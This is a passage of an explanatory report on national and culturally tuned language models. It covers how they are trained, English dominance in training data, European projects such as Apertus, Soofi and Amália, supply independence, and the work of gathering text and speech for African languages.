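# National and culturally tuned language models: how they are built and whether they differ in knowledge and values

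## What national language models are and how they are made

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out requests. Companies in the United States and China have made virtually all of the highest-ranked models. Since about 2023, governments, firms and universities elsewhere have been building their own, usually describing them as "sovereign AI". Their backers argue that a society needs a model that works well in its language, reflects its culture and keeps running whatever a foreign supplier decides. In *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, including data centres and data collections as well as models.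 About a third of the projects concern models, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

### A working definition

There is no generally accepted definition of a national language model. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) based a working definition on how the term "sovereign LLM" is used in policy reports, industry memos, interviews and government programmes. Under this definition, a model is national if it meets three conditions. First, domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically with public funding or in line with a national AI agenda. Second, the training data comes from local sources, or the developers have curated it to reflect the country's languages, culture and values. Third, the model's backers present it, openly or by implication, as the country's alternative to the globally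 dominant, mainly English-centred models.

The definition allows developers to build on an existing model. Chae and colleagues count Typhoon, from the Thai company SCBX, although it derives from Llama 3, a model by the American company Meta. They also count Qwen2, from China's Alibaba, whereas CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes only government-backed projects and excludes China and the United States. Conflicting results about "sovereign models" can therefore both be correct, because they may describe different lists of models. The definition is also of limited use for judging a model, because its three conditions concern who made the model, how they present it and what data went into it, and a model can meet all three and still behave much like its foreign rivals.

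A culturally tuned model is one that a developer in any country has trained further to serve one language community or culture. For example, Alibaba made SeaLLM from Llama 2, enlarging its vocabulary and adjusting its behaviour to Southeast Asian customs and legal requirements, according to NVIDIA's *Regional LLMs SEA-LION and SeaLLM Serve Languages and Cultures of Southeast Asia*. SeaLLM is not the national model of any Southeast Asian country, whereas Typhoon is both national and culturally tuned.

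### From raw text to assistant

Work on a new model starts with the tokeniser, which cuts text into the units, called tokens, that the model reads and writes. Developers derive it from the statistics of sample text, so a frequent string gets its own token and a rare one is split into several. A tokeniser fitted to English therefore uses more tokens for a Tamil sentence than for its English equivalent. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that with an English-only tokeniser, Tamil's share of the text a model trained on was 41 percent lower than its share of the text sampled for training. A tokeniser contains very little cultural information, but it affects how much of a language the model can take in during later stages.

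Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model learns to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers call this training from scratch when the parameters start out random. During pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge of festivals, court systems and school curricula, and learns how writers in each language usually talk about them. The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet answer requests.

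Few countries can afford this stage at full scale, so many projects begin with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. This base model then goes through continued pretraining, in which it learns to predict more text, usually in the local language. Newspapers, statutes and novels can add local content, but local-language text does not always have it. Documents translated from English, for example, can teach a model a lot of Hindi but very little about India. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA, the American chip company, combined natural text in Indian languages with documents that a Google model, Gemma 4, had translated from English. The sources covered general web pages, education, mathematics and science, and the translated collection came to about 2.8 trillion tokens, more than NVIDIA used for the model itself, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and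 Lightning* (2026).

Developers also include English in the training data on purpose. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes Hebrew models whose continued pretraining, the stage meant to adapt the base model to Hebrew, used a mixture that was one-quarter English. The English was meant to keep the model from losing what it had already learned and to let it apply reasoning from English text to Hebrew questions.

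Instruction tuning turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it on example requests and answers. Whoever writes the examples decides how formally the assistant addresses people, how much advice it volunteers and when it declines. Writing examples is slow, so existing ones can be translated instead. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to translate English examples into Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. Those examples covered mathematics, code and science, where culture matters little. Translating examples about family quarrels or condolence letters would also carry over the manners of the English originals.

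In preference training, judges compare several answers, and the model is trained towards the kind they prefer. This is the most direct way to shape a model's values. For example, if judges prefer a reply that advises a young adult to defer to their parents over one that advises independence, the model becomes more likely to advise deference. A project can recruit judges in its own country or reuse a public collection of judgments made elsewhere.

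Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can take place at any of these stages. The outputs may serve as text to predict, example answers or judgments, and the trained model acquires the other model's habits as well as its skills. This may happen even when a model is trained from scratch, because that term means that its parameters are new, not that its training text is local. Soofi, a German project with government support, pretrains its own model for German and English. The data tables in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) list 174.9 billion tokens of synthetic code from an NVIDIA collection and 117 billion tokens of German text from a machine-translated version of NVIDIA's English web collection. The German set, used twice, made up about 1 percent of the training mixture, so its influence may be slight.

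### Why English dominates

National projects position their models against ones trained mostly on English text. Chae and colleagues put the English share of training text at roughly 92 to 95 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3 and for Llama 3. Nayeem and Rafiei's *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) gives 89.7 percent for Llama 2 and nearly 90 percent for Anthropic's Claude 2.

All of those models are old by now, and the large laboratories seldom publish a breakdown for newer ones. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates the breakdown for open-weight models by having each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and identifying the language of every passage. By this estimate, English makes up a far larger share of the training data of widely used open-weight models than of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most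 developers draw from. About 40 percent of Common Crawl documents are in English. For Llama 2, whose true mix Meta disclosed, the estimate matched well, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model. A rank correlation measures how well the order of the languages matches, so the method is better evidence that English leads by a wide margin than of any exact percentage.

Exact figures from 2026 for the English share of training data exist for smaller multilingual models. In *MrBERT* (2026), English supplies 4.12 trillion of 6.11 trillion training tokens, or 67 percent. In *ModernELECTRA* (2026), the English share starts at 47.5 percent and falls to 29.8 percent by the third stage of training. Both models are encoders, which turn text into numerical representations for search and classification and do not chat. Their developers aimed to cover dozens of languages, so I would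 not treat either model's English share as typical of a general assistant.

 

The supply of text partly explains this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, a widely used multilingual web collection, holds 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. Subject matter is another reason. *ModernELECTRA* kept English as the largest language because it was the main source of scientific and technical knowledge and of code. Incentives also play a part. Takase and Honda found that scores on translated mathematics and general-knowledge tests rise with the total computation spent on a model, regardless of language, while scores on Japanese culture rise with the computation spent on Japanese. A laboratory that competes on the general tests therefore has little reason to buy more Japanese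 text.

National projects also need English training text, but they can choose which text to use. The Arabic-centred *Jais 2* (2026) trained twelve small models on three English web collections and compared the results in English and Arabic. One collection gave the best English scores, but *Jais 2* used a different one that gave the best Arabic scores.

The English in these collections is also disproportionately American. Nayeem and Rafiei compared 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms across six pretraining collections and 21 public datasets for later stages of training. American forms were more common in every one. They made up 76 percent of the matches in the later-stage data and 87 percent in the data that teaches preferences about safety. The counts suggest where much of the material comes from, including the judgments used in preference training. They don't measure moral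 outlook, since British and American writers may hold the same opinions.

### Four claims and one slogan

Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, gave the best-known statement of what a national model is for. He told the World Governments Summit in Dubai in 2024 that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history" (Caulfield, *NVIDIA CEO*, on the company's blog). In the fuller wording that Scaria reported for the news site Zawya, the country's data is what codifies its culture. Huang then urged countries to put that data into a language model of their own. The claim to be tested is therefore that a culture present in the data still shows in the model's behaviour after training. Huang has a commercial interest in the answer because NVIDIA supplies the processors for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks.

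The slogan conflates four things that a national model might offer. The first is more accurate and natural use of the local language. Portugal's Amália, for example, is built specifically for the Portuguese of Portugal (Jungco, 2026, *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*). The second is better cultural knowledge, meaning knowledge of a society's history, institutions, customs and etiquette. The third is different cultural values, meaning what members of the society consider important, right or acceptable. The fourth is supply independence, the ability to keep running and changing AI systems if a foreign supplier withdraws, raises prices or changes terms.

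Each of these can come without the others. Training on translated text improves a model's Hindi without adding knowledge of India. Chae and colleagues asked models to advise a business traveller on Thai etiquette, including which parts of the body Thais regard as high or low. A model can answer that perfectly and still give a Thai user advice about marriage or debt that rests on American assumptions. A domestic developer does not guarantee local knowledge either. In the same study, several domestic models did worse than foreign ones on questions about their own countries.

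Supply independence is the least connected to the other three, and events in June 2026 showed why governments want it. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for every customer, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports. Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. A country with a model on its own computers could have kept that model running throughout, whatever its values. Switzerland's Apertus is useful in this way. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS found that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. This is good evidence for control and for language, but it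 doesn't show whether Apertus has Swiss views.

Values matter most to people who worry about many users depending on a few similar systems. Human advisers err in different directions, and someone who doubts one can ask another. If hundreds of millions of people consult models with the same leanings, they all get the same slanted judgments, and asking a second model does little to correct them. National models could reduce this problem if they give different judgments, but the number of such models is poor evidence that they do. By CNAS's count, 14 of the 25 government-backed model projects that disclose a base model use Llama, and models with a common base may well share its leanings. Difference is also not a merit in itself, since a model can differ because it is less accurate.

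### The main projects by region

Some national projects build a model from scratch, and others adapt an existing one. According to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, Malaysia's ILMU began from scratch, while Singapore's SEA-LION builds on existing open-weight models and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI builds on SEA-LION. SEA-LION dates from November 2023, according to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*. India has the newest releases. Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) covers Chariot-1, and 김 (2026), in *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전*, a survey for ZDNet Korea, covers Eka-1 and Sarvam AI's 30- and 105-billion-parameter models.

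| Region | Project and developer | Starting model | Release or status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Eka-1, Soket AI | From scratch | Shown 3 November 2026; weights public by early December | 김 |
| India | Chariot-1, Chariot AI | From scratch | Launched 26 November 2026 | Prokerala |
| South Korea | A.X K1, consortium led by SK Telecom | From scratch | Open weights; 519 billion parameters | CNAS |
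| Japan | Swallow, research team in Tokyo | Llama 3.1 | Version 0.5 of the 8-billion-parameter model in tests of May 2026 | Takase and Honda |
| Southeast Asia | SEA-LION, AI Singapore | Existing open-weight models | Model family, first launched in late 2023 | Fulcrum |
| Southeast Asia | ILMU, YTL with Universiti Malaya | From scratch | Launched August 2025 | Fulcrum |
| Gulf | Jais 2, Arabic-centred model family | Own pretraining on Arabic and English | Technical report August 2026 | *Jais 2* |
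| Europe | Apertus, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre | From scratch | Released September 2025 | 김 |
| Europe | Soofi, German universities, institutes and start-ups | Own pretraining, partly on NVIDIA data | Technical report July 2026 | *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* |
| Africa | Government-backed projects in Egypt and Uganda | Alibaba's Qwen | On CNAS's list in mid-2026 | CNAS |

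## Stating the purpose: secure supply, language service or different values

A project has to rank its aims before it can plan its budget, because each costs money at a different stage. Supply independence needs computing capacity, engineers and a new training run every year or two, since a model soon falls behind without retraining. Improving how a model handles a language needs text and people who can tell good usage from bad. Distinct values depend mostly on who writes and judges the example answers, which needs people and very little computing.

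*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* reports that pretraining the German model Soofi S from scratch took about 253,000 processor-hours on NVIDIA's B200 chips. Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026) describe in *AMALIA Technical Report* how they made Portugal's Amália with less computing, by reworking the last phase of another European model's pretraining and then turning the result into an assistant. Their running times add up to about 26,000 processor-hours on the H100, an older NVIDIA chip. Preference training, the stage that acts most directly on values, took 768 of those hours, or 3 percent. A government that mainly wants different values can therefore try to get them without a large data centre, if it pays for the people to do the work.

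### What the European projects are for

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents a Swiss model meant to correct two faults in existing open models: disregard for the rights of people whose text is used in training, and poor coverage of smaller languages. To protect those rights, the team trained only on openly available text, filtered out personal data and dropped pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. It also applied the opt-outs it found in January 2025 to older copies of the web. To make the model less able to recite passages word for word, the team left some tokens out of the calculation that drives learning. The 15 trillion training tokens cover 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of the text is not English.

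Switzerland itself plays a small part in this. One appendix lists possible Swiss data that the team did not use in pretraining, and another contains the Swiss AI Charter, a set of principles for the model's answers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues use the design's "core values" to mean compliance and multilingualism. Public AI, an organisation that hosts the model, lists the project's values as transparency, multilingualism and public service in its notice *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). These are principles for running a public project, and people in many countries would agree with them. The current version, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026 and also accepts images and audio. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the release statement from the Swiss supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026), that Apertus was not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models.

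The Soofi team gives three reasons for its model: most open releases conceal their training data, German gets too little attention, and long documents are expensive to process. The team makes no claim about German values. Speaking to Ermisch (2026) for *AI made in Germany*, Jörg Bienert, who co-founded the industry association that coordinates the project, argued for the project as a way to secure supply. The US government can block foreign access to American models, as its order of June 2026 showed, and the suppliers set the prices and hold their customers' sensitive data.

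Comparing Soofi S with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano also gives unusually clear evidence of the effect of extra German text. The two models have the same architecture, so most of the difference between them should come from the training data. German made up 7.2 percent of Soofi S's main training phase and 15.3 percent of the next, while all non-English languages together made up 5 percent in NVIDIA's recipe. On a test of German proficiency, Soofi S scored 88.8 and the NVIDIA model 73.7. On exam questions about regional knowledge of Germany, the gap was only 1.5 points, and a model from Alibaba tied with Soofi S. The two data mixtures differ in other ways too, but the extra German seems to have improved the model's German far more than its knowledge of Germany.

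Two multilingual projects serve the European Union as a whole. EuroLLM, funded by the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) says the project aims to support European citizens whose languages existing open models serve badly. OpenEuroLLM is a separate consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres. Its *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* promises models that are open, comply with EU rules and preserve "linguistic and cultural diversity". AI Sweden, one of the partners, puts digital sovereignty and competitiveness first in *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026).

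The consortium's first model, Prelude 9B, dates from 2 December 2026. It covers 36 languages, but about 80 percent of its training mix is English, according to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*. The model only predicts text and has not yet been instruction-tuned, so it is too early to assess what values its answers express.

Amália is the only one of these models whose developers give a particular national culture as a main aim. Simplício and colleagues wanted to prioritise European Portuguese "and its cultural context", because models trained on Portuguese mostly learn the Brazilian variety. They took 5.8 billion tokens from Portugal's national web archive, about 5 percent of the text in the pretraining phase they reworked. A Google model rated how European each model's Portuguese was on a 100-point scale. Amália scored 95.9, compared with 70.5 for EuroLLM-9B, from the family it derives from, and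 88.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B. On multiple-choice questions from Portuguese school-leaving exams, Amália got 68.4 percent right, compared with 55.2 percent for EuroLLM and 81.3 percent for Gemma. No benchmark in the report measures moral or social attitudes.

The Dutch research organisation TNO began GPT-NL with two partners in 2023 to train a Dutch model on lawfully obtained text, and their main concern is copyright. The French company Mistral has commercial reasons to stress independence. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) presents the company's October release as a bet on EU sovereignty while the United States and China compete in open-weight models.

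| Project | Main stated aims | Training text | Size and latest version | Cultural values | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Data compliance, many languages | 15 trillion tokens, 1,811 languages (version 1) | 8 and 70 billion parameters; version 1.5, July 2026 | Charter in an appendix | Hernández-Cano and colleagues; CSCS |
| Soofi S | Openness, strong German, low running costs | 27 trillion tokens, mainly English and German | 31.6 billion; report of July 2026 | No claim | *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* |
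| Amália | European Portuguese and its cultural context | About 107 billion tokens added to EuroLLM-9B | 9 billion; report of March 2026 | Culture in the aims, no test of values | Simplício and colleagues |
| EuroLLM | All official EU languages | 4 trillion tokens, 35 languages | 22.6 billion; December 2025 | Not among the aims | *EuroLLM-22B* |
| Prelude | Openness, compliance, diversity | 10 trillion tokens, 36 languages | 9.1 billion; December 2026 | "Cultural diversity" among the aims | OpenEuroLLM |

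### The layers of supply independence

Most of these projects advertise independence, which can apply to chips, data centres, the base model, training data, staff and the ability to modify the result. A project can be more independent in some of these areas than in others. For each area, it helps to ask what would happen to a working model, and to the plans for its successor, if the supplier withdrew.

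Europe has the least control over chips. All five models in the table were trained on NVIDIA processors. If the United States banned exports, the machines already in Lugano and Munich would still work, so the present models would keep running. But Europe could not repair or expand those machines, and after a few years it could not seriously attempt a new model.

The situation is much better for data centres. CSCS trained Apertus on its own supercomputer, OpenEuroLLM used the Leonardo system in Italy, and Deutsche Telekom operates the Munich facility where Soofi S was trained. The Soofi team regards training on German soil under European rules as part of the model's sovereignty, although Telekom built the facility with NVIDIA. The difficulty is capacity. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the project's coordinator, Jan Hajič, named computing power for the final models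 as a significant challenge.

Four of the five projects trained their own parameters from scratch, and the fifth, Amália, uses a base model from a European project. But the designs are often foreign. The Soofi team used NVIDIA's unmodified architecture and its tokeniser. OpenEuroLLM closely followed the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3 but trained its own tokeniser for European languages. Using foreign designs hardly affects security of supply, because nobody can withdraw a design once it is published.

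Something similar holds for training data. Three NVIDIA web collections supplied about half of the text assembled for the main phase of Soofi S. The team has its own copies regardless of what NVIDIA does, but would have to find or build a replacement when the collections went out of date. German text under German control is scarcer. The team licensed an archive of 193 million newspaper and trade-press articles, which made up 1.3 percent of the main phase, and it calls the supply of high-quality German text the main bottleneck for further progress.

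Most staff are local because universities and public institutes do much of the work. OpenEuroLLM is a partial exception because it is co-led by AMD Silo AI, a subsidiary of the American chip company AMD.

The European projects do best at letting others modify their models. Anyone may download Apertus, retrain it and inspect how its developers made it. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that Prelude is nearly as open, though the data for its final phase is still to be released. According to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, the Apertus team knew of at least 70 deployments and more than a hundred derived models. One of these derived models is a version of Singapore's SEA-LION. AI Singapore, which would have had no use for a distinctively Swiss model, chose Apertus because it could see exactly what had gone into it.

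This openness means that developers must do without some good material, because they can use only text that they can disclose. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that works with Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested it for a city information service, has not yet used it in client projects. The lag may be acceptable for translating confidential documents that would otherwise be sent abroad, but probably not for a ministry that wants the most capable assistant available.

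### Buying independence from several suppliers

No European country controls every layer, and few could afford to. Some people in the industry therefore describe sovereignty as having a choice. In the Fortune newsletter *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, Gordon (2026) suggests that countries can take models, chips and processing power from different sources and add their own adjustments. He notes that sovereignty means protecting personal data in Europe, local industry in the Middle East and much of Asia, and continued access in smaller economies. Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company Votee AI trained a Cantonese model for around $250,000, told him that nobody wants to be dependent on a supplier "who can turn it off".

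A second supplier helps only if it remains available when the first is cut off. The American order of June 2026 affected one company, so customers who also had a contract with another supplier could switch to it. Contracts with two American suppliers would give no protection against a wider order. Adding a Chinese supplier spreads the risk but exposes the customer to a second government's decisions. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them concerning models and agents, as AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict the overseas deployment of listed models but excludes technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

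That exemption matters to every project that builds on Qwen, including the government-backed ones in Egypt and Uganda. They could keep using and modifying the versions they have downloaded, but they have no assurance that Alibaba will publish the next one. A prudent team therefore keeps its own copies of the weights and code and tests in advance how well its local training data works on a different base model.

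Demand for choice has also led foreign companies to supply sovereign systems. Canada's Cohere developed Takane, a Japanese model, with Fujitsu, and Mistral released Saba for Arabic and several South Asian languages. Gordon reports that in September 2026 Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax. Buying such a system can remove the risk of a sudden cut-off if the buyer receives the weights, may retrain them and may keep using them after the contract ends. Without those three rights, the buyer still depends on a foreign supplier, even if the model has a local brand.

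European governments discuss this mostly in terms of capacity. When EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of spending about €30 billion on seven very large computing centres and at least €500 billion on technological sovereignty more broadly, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Money spent that way goes to the layers where Europe is weakest, but it doesn't change the advice a model gives.

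### Independence without distinct values, and the reverse

Supply independence and distinct values vary separately, and real models exist for all four combinations. The rows below show who controls most of the layers, from a given country's point of view. The columns show whether the developers tried to fit the model's behavior to a particular society.

| | No such attempt | Deliberate attempt |
|---|---|---|
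| Domestic control of most layers | Soofi S, for Germany | DeepSeek, for China |
| Foreign control of most layers | Claude Fable 5, for Germany | SeaLLM, for Southeast Asia |

Soofi S would keep running in Munich if every American AI company left Europe, but its developers have not tried to give it German values. Claude Fable 5 offers a German ministry neither independence from American AI companies nor German values, as the ministry would have discovered in June. DeepSeek operates under Chinese rules that have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. Those are the state's values and may differ from what people in China believe. The company has also relied on NVIDIA chips, so it is not fully independent.

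With SeaLLM, which people tend to overlook, Alibaba gave Southeast Asia a model tuned to local norms but no control over its development. Users there can keep using the version they have because its weights are public. Humain's Arabic model also belongs in the lower row. Its column depends on how MiniMax handled questions of conduct, which we can't infer from the choice of language.

Apertus does not fit a single category. Its charter is meant to guide the model's answers, but it came after pretraining, which had little to do with Switzerland.

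### Whether diversity follows from independence

Someone who cares about diverse values may still favour spending on secure supply, expecting diversity to follow. A development team makes hundreds of decisions about which pages to filter out, which examples to write and which answers to reward. Separate teams will not all decide alike, so their models should differ even if nobody intends it. Separate ownership also limits how many people any one decision affects. When a company with a billion users changes how its model talks about divorce, the advice changes for all of them, but a canton that runs its own copy of Apertus is unaffected.

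These teams are separate organisations but get much of their material from the same places. NVIDIA's public collections of example requests and answers went into the later pretraining of Soofi S and the instruction tuning of EuroLLM-22B and Amália. They supplied 57 percent of Amália's instruction-tuning tokens. More than half of that is mathematics, science and code, which have little to do with values, but the general chat examples alone make up 24 percent, more than all the data labelled as purely Portuguese.

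The judgments about which answers are better overlap too. For EuroLLM-22B, the developers generated answers with several open models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, and kept those that an automatic scorer built on Google's Gemma 2 rated highest. Simplício and colleagues had Amália write 32 answers to each of many prompts and let ArmoRM, an existing scoring model, pick the best and the worst. Most of the choices between a better and a worse answer therefore involved no Portuguese person. The team did add safety examples adapted to Portuguese culture, and a linguist curated 200 examples, but these 200 concern matters such as spelling, idiom and wordplay.

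The main reason to expect the models to give different advice about marriage or debt was that separate teams would make separate choices. These overlaps remove that reason, though they do not prove that the advice would be the same.

A weaker version of the argument from independence still has some force. Unlike a customer of a closed service, a country that holds a model's weights and has people who can retrain it can change the model's values later. Amália's preference training took twelve hours on 64 processors, so its developers could replace ArmoRM's scores with the judgments of Portuguese readers and rerun the stage overnight. Finding those readers and deciding whose judgment should count would take more work than the retraining.

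## Gathering text and speech where little exists: African languages

Portugal's Amália team could take 5.8 billion tokens from a single national web archive. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) pooled three large public web collections and found 500 million tokens of Hausa, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. Developers who want to build a model with knowledge of African societies therefore have to find or create much of their text, and their method largely determines what that text is about.

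### How much text there is

Yu and colleagues counted tokens with Google's Gemma 3 tokeniser. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) used the same tokeniser in *HPLT 3.0*, so the two sets of figures are comparable. They counted about 17 trillion tokens in FineWeb, a standard collection of English web pages. The Wikipedia counts for African languages come from greenman.co.za, a South African site. The English Wikipedia count is derived from a total in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026).

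| Language | Tokens of web text | English has | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17 trillion | – | over 6.5 million |
| Swahili | 2.92 billion | 5,800 times as much | 100,484 |
| Amharic | 989 million | 17,000 times as much | 15,439 |
| Hausa | 500 million | 34,000 times as much | 65,572 |
| isiZulu | 350 million | 49,000 times as much | 11,707 |
| Yoruba | 258 million | 66,000 times as much | 35,586 |

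The real gap is probably wider, because the African figures combine three collections while the English figure covers one, and because tokenisers tend to split African words into more pieces. The number of speakers explains little of the gap. Oepen and colleagues found 3.2 billion tokens of Basque, more than the Swahili total, although Basque has under a million speakers.

Models do worse in languages with less text. Azime and colleagues, who work with the African research network Masakhane, compared the amount of web text in 14 African languages with the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. Fourteen languages is a small sample, but the failures in the lowest-ranking languages were clear. GPT-4o often refused prompts in Fon, Tigrinya or Bambara, or answered them in English.

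### What the web text contains

A web crawler collects pages in many languages, and a program called a language identifier sorts them. These programs make two kinds of mistakes with African languages. tech.africa's *Pleias, GSMA release CommonLingua for 61 African languages* reports that existing identifiers often label Swahili or Hausa pages as English or French, so those pages never reach the right collection. Identifiers also put pages from a large language into the collection of a smaller, related one. If the large language has a million pages and one in a thousand is mislabeled this way, the smaller language's collection gains 1,000 wrong pages. If it has only 500 real pages, two-thirds of the collection will be in the wrong language.

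*FineWeb2* (2025) reports that, in the worst cases, pages in the wrong language made up more than 90 percent of a language's collection. To remove them, the team listed words that are common in one language and rare in all others, then dropped pages that contained none of these words unless the web address pointed to the right language. The problem is smaller for the larger African languages. Readers who checked a Yoruba sample for Oepen and colleagues put the share of pages in the wrong language at between 4 and 11 percent.

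Correctly labelled text is often religious. *FineWeb2* covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70 percent of them more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Language identifiers contribute to this. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) explains that they were trained on religious text for most smaller languages because little else was available, so they recognise a psalm more reliably than a football forum. A model can learn grammar and vocabulary from a Bible translation, but the content is the same in every language. Although Christianity matters a great deal in many African societies, a model can't learn from scripture how a Malian family settles a land dispute.

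Other text is translated from sources with no connection to its readers. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), a thesis, describes a collection of 5,898 Hausa sentences paired with translations that turned out to have been made in Iran. To cover West African subjects, the project added 2,767 newly translated sentences from Global Voices and the Nigerian paper Premium Times.

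### Translating, writing and annotating

Machine translation is the quickest way to get more text. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate English web pages and mathematics problems into 17 African languages, which gave them 324 million tokens. They also ran an automatic quality check on about a billion existing sentence pairs from Meta's translation project NLLB, but only four million, or 0.4 percent, passed.

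The translated pages helped only a little. In tests on a small Gemma model, adding computer code and English mathematics raised the score on African-language mathematics from 10.7 to 14.7. Adding the translated pages as well raised it to 14.8, and the score for general knowledge fell slightly. The clearest gain was in translation, by about one point. The pages cover food, history, politics and other subjects, but in the way English-language websites do.

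Projects can instead commission original text on any subject they need, but writing it is slow. A full-time writer producing 2,000 words a day would need roughly 250 years to double the existing Yoruba text, assuming two tokens per word. Commissioned writing therefore makes more sense for tests and example answers, where a few thousand good items make a difference, than for pretraining.

Volunteers can do most for a language by labelling existing text. Masakhane's members have built collections such as MasakhaNER, in which speakers marked the names of people, places and organisations in African-language text. *CommonLID* used a similar approach to check web pages in 109 languages and varieties, many of them African. More than eighty volunteers, most of them language-technology researchers, labelled about 523,000 lines, and anyone who annotated 100 documents could become a co-author. Only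 13 percent of the lines had more than one annotator, but annotators disagreed on those only 3 percent of the time, mostly about varieties of Arabic.

The volunteers saw only pages that an existing identifier had already picked out, so they could not label text that every identifier misses. Even so, a small number of labels like theirs can help developers build better identifiers, which can then sort millions of pages more accurately. One such identifier is CommonLingua, which covers 61 African languages and comes from the French company Pleias and GSMA, the mobile operators' association. It reaches 83 percent accuracy on *CommonLID*, more than ten points ahead of its main rivals, according to tech.africa.

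### Recording speech

Around 40 million people in West Africa speak Bambara or a close relative, but few Bambara speakers can write the language, so projects that collect it have to record speech. The largest effort of this kind is African Next Voices, a consortium led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria. The Gates Foundation supports it, according to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a report from Meta on speech recognition. The consortium aims to collect over 9,000 hours of transcribed speech in 18 languages. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) presents the South African part.

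The work involved is best documented for the Malian part. In *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP*, Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues (2025) describe how trained helpers recorded 512 people talking about familiar subjects such as farming, health and food. Software cut the silences from the 612 hours of recordings, leaving 423 hours of speech. A speech-recognition model then drafted transcripts and people corrected them, which took 17 hours of work for each hour of speech, down from 36 with an earlier model. People checked the transcripts for 159 hours of speech.

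If each hour of speech takes 17 hours to transcribe, 9,000 hours would take about 85 person-years, although the work should go faster in languages with more practised writers. At 150 words a minute, the transcripts would come to about 80 million words across all 18 languages, which is too little to pretrain a large model. But in them people describe their own lives in their own words, and the web has very little text of that kind.

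The Malian team also found a drawback to clean recordings. African Next Voices wanted uniform data, so the helpers kept background noise and switches into French to a minimum. The best model trained on this data got 29 percent of words wrong on similar recordings and 38 percent on a noisier mixture that included street interviews. Native speakers slightly preferred an earlier model trained on ordinary, messier speech, even though it made more errors by the automatic count. Still, one of the team's models is small enough to run inside a reading app on a cheap phone without an internet connection, which matters a good deal in Mali.

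Other projects collect speech more broadly. For *WAXAL* (2026), 5,021 people in sub-Saharan Africa and Madagascar described pictures on at least 50 culturally grounded topics, and the release includes about 11,760 hours of untranscribed speech. NaijaVoices has 1,800 hours of Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba speech, according to *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), while earlier recordings of Kikuyu and Dholuo in Kenya often contain only religious readings.

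### Models built for African languages

Most of the models trained from scratch are very small. InkubaLM, from the South African company Lelapa AI, covers five languages.

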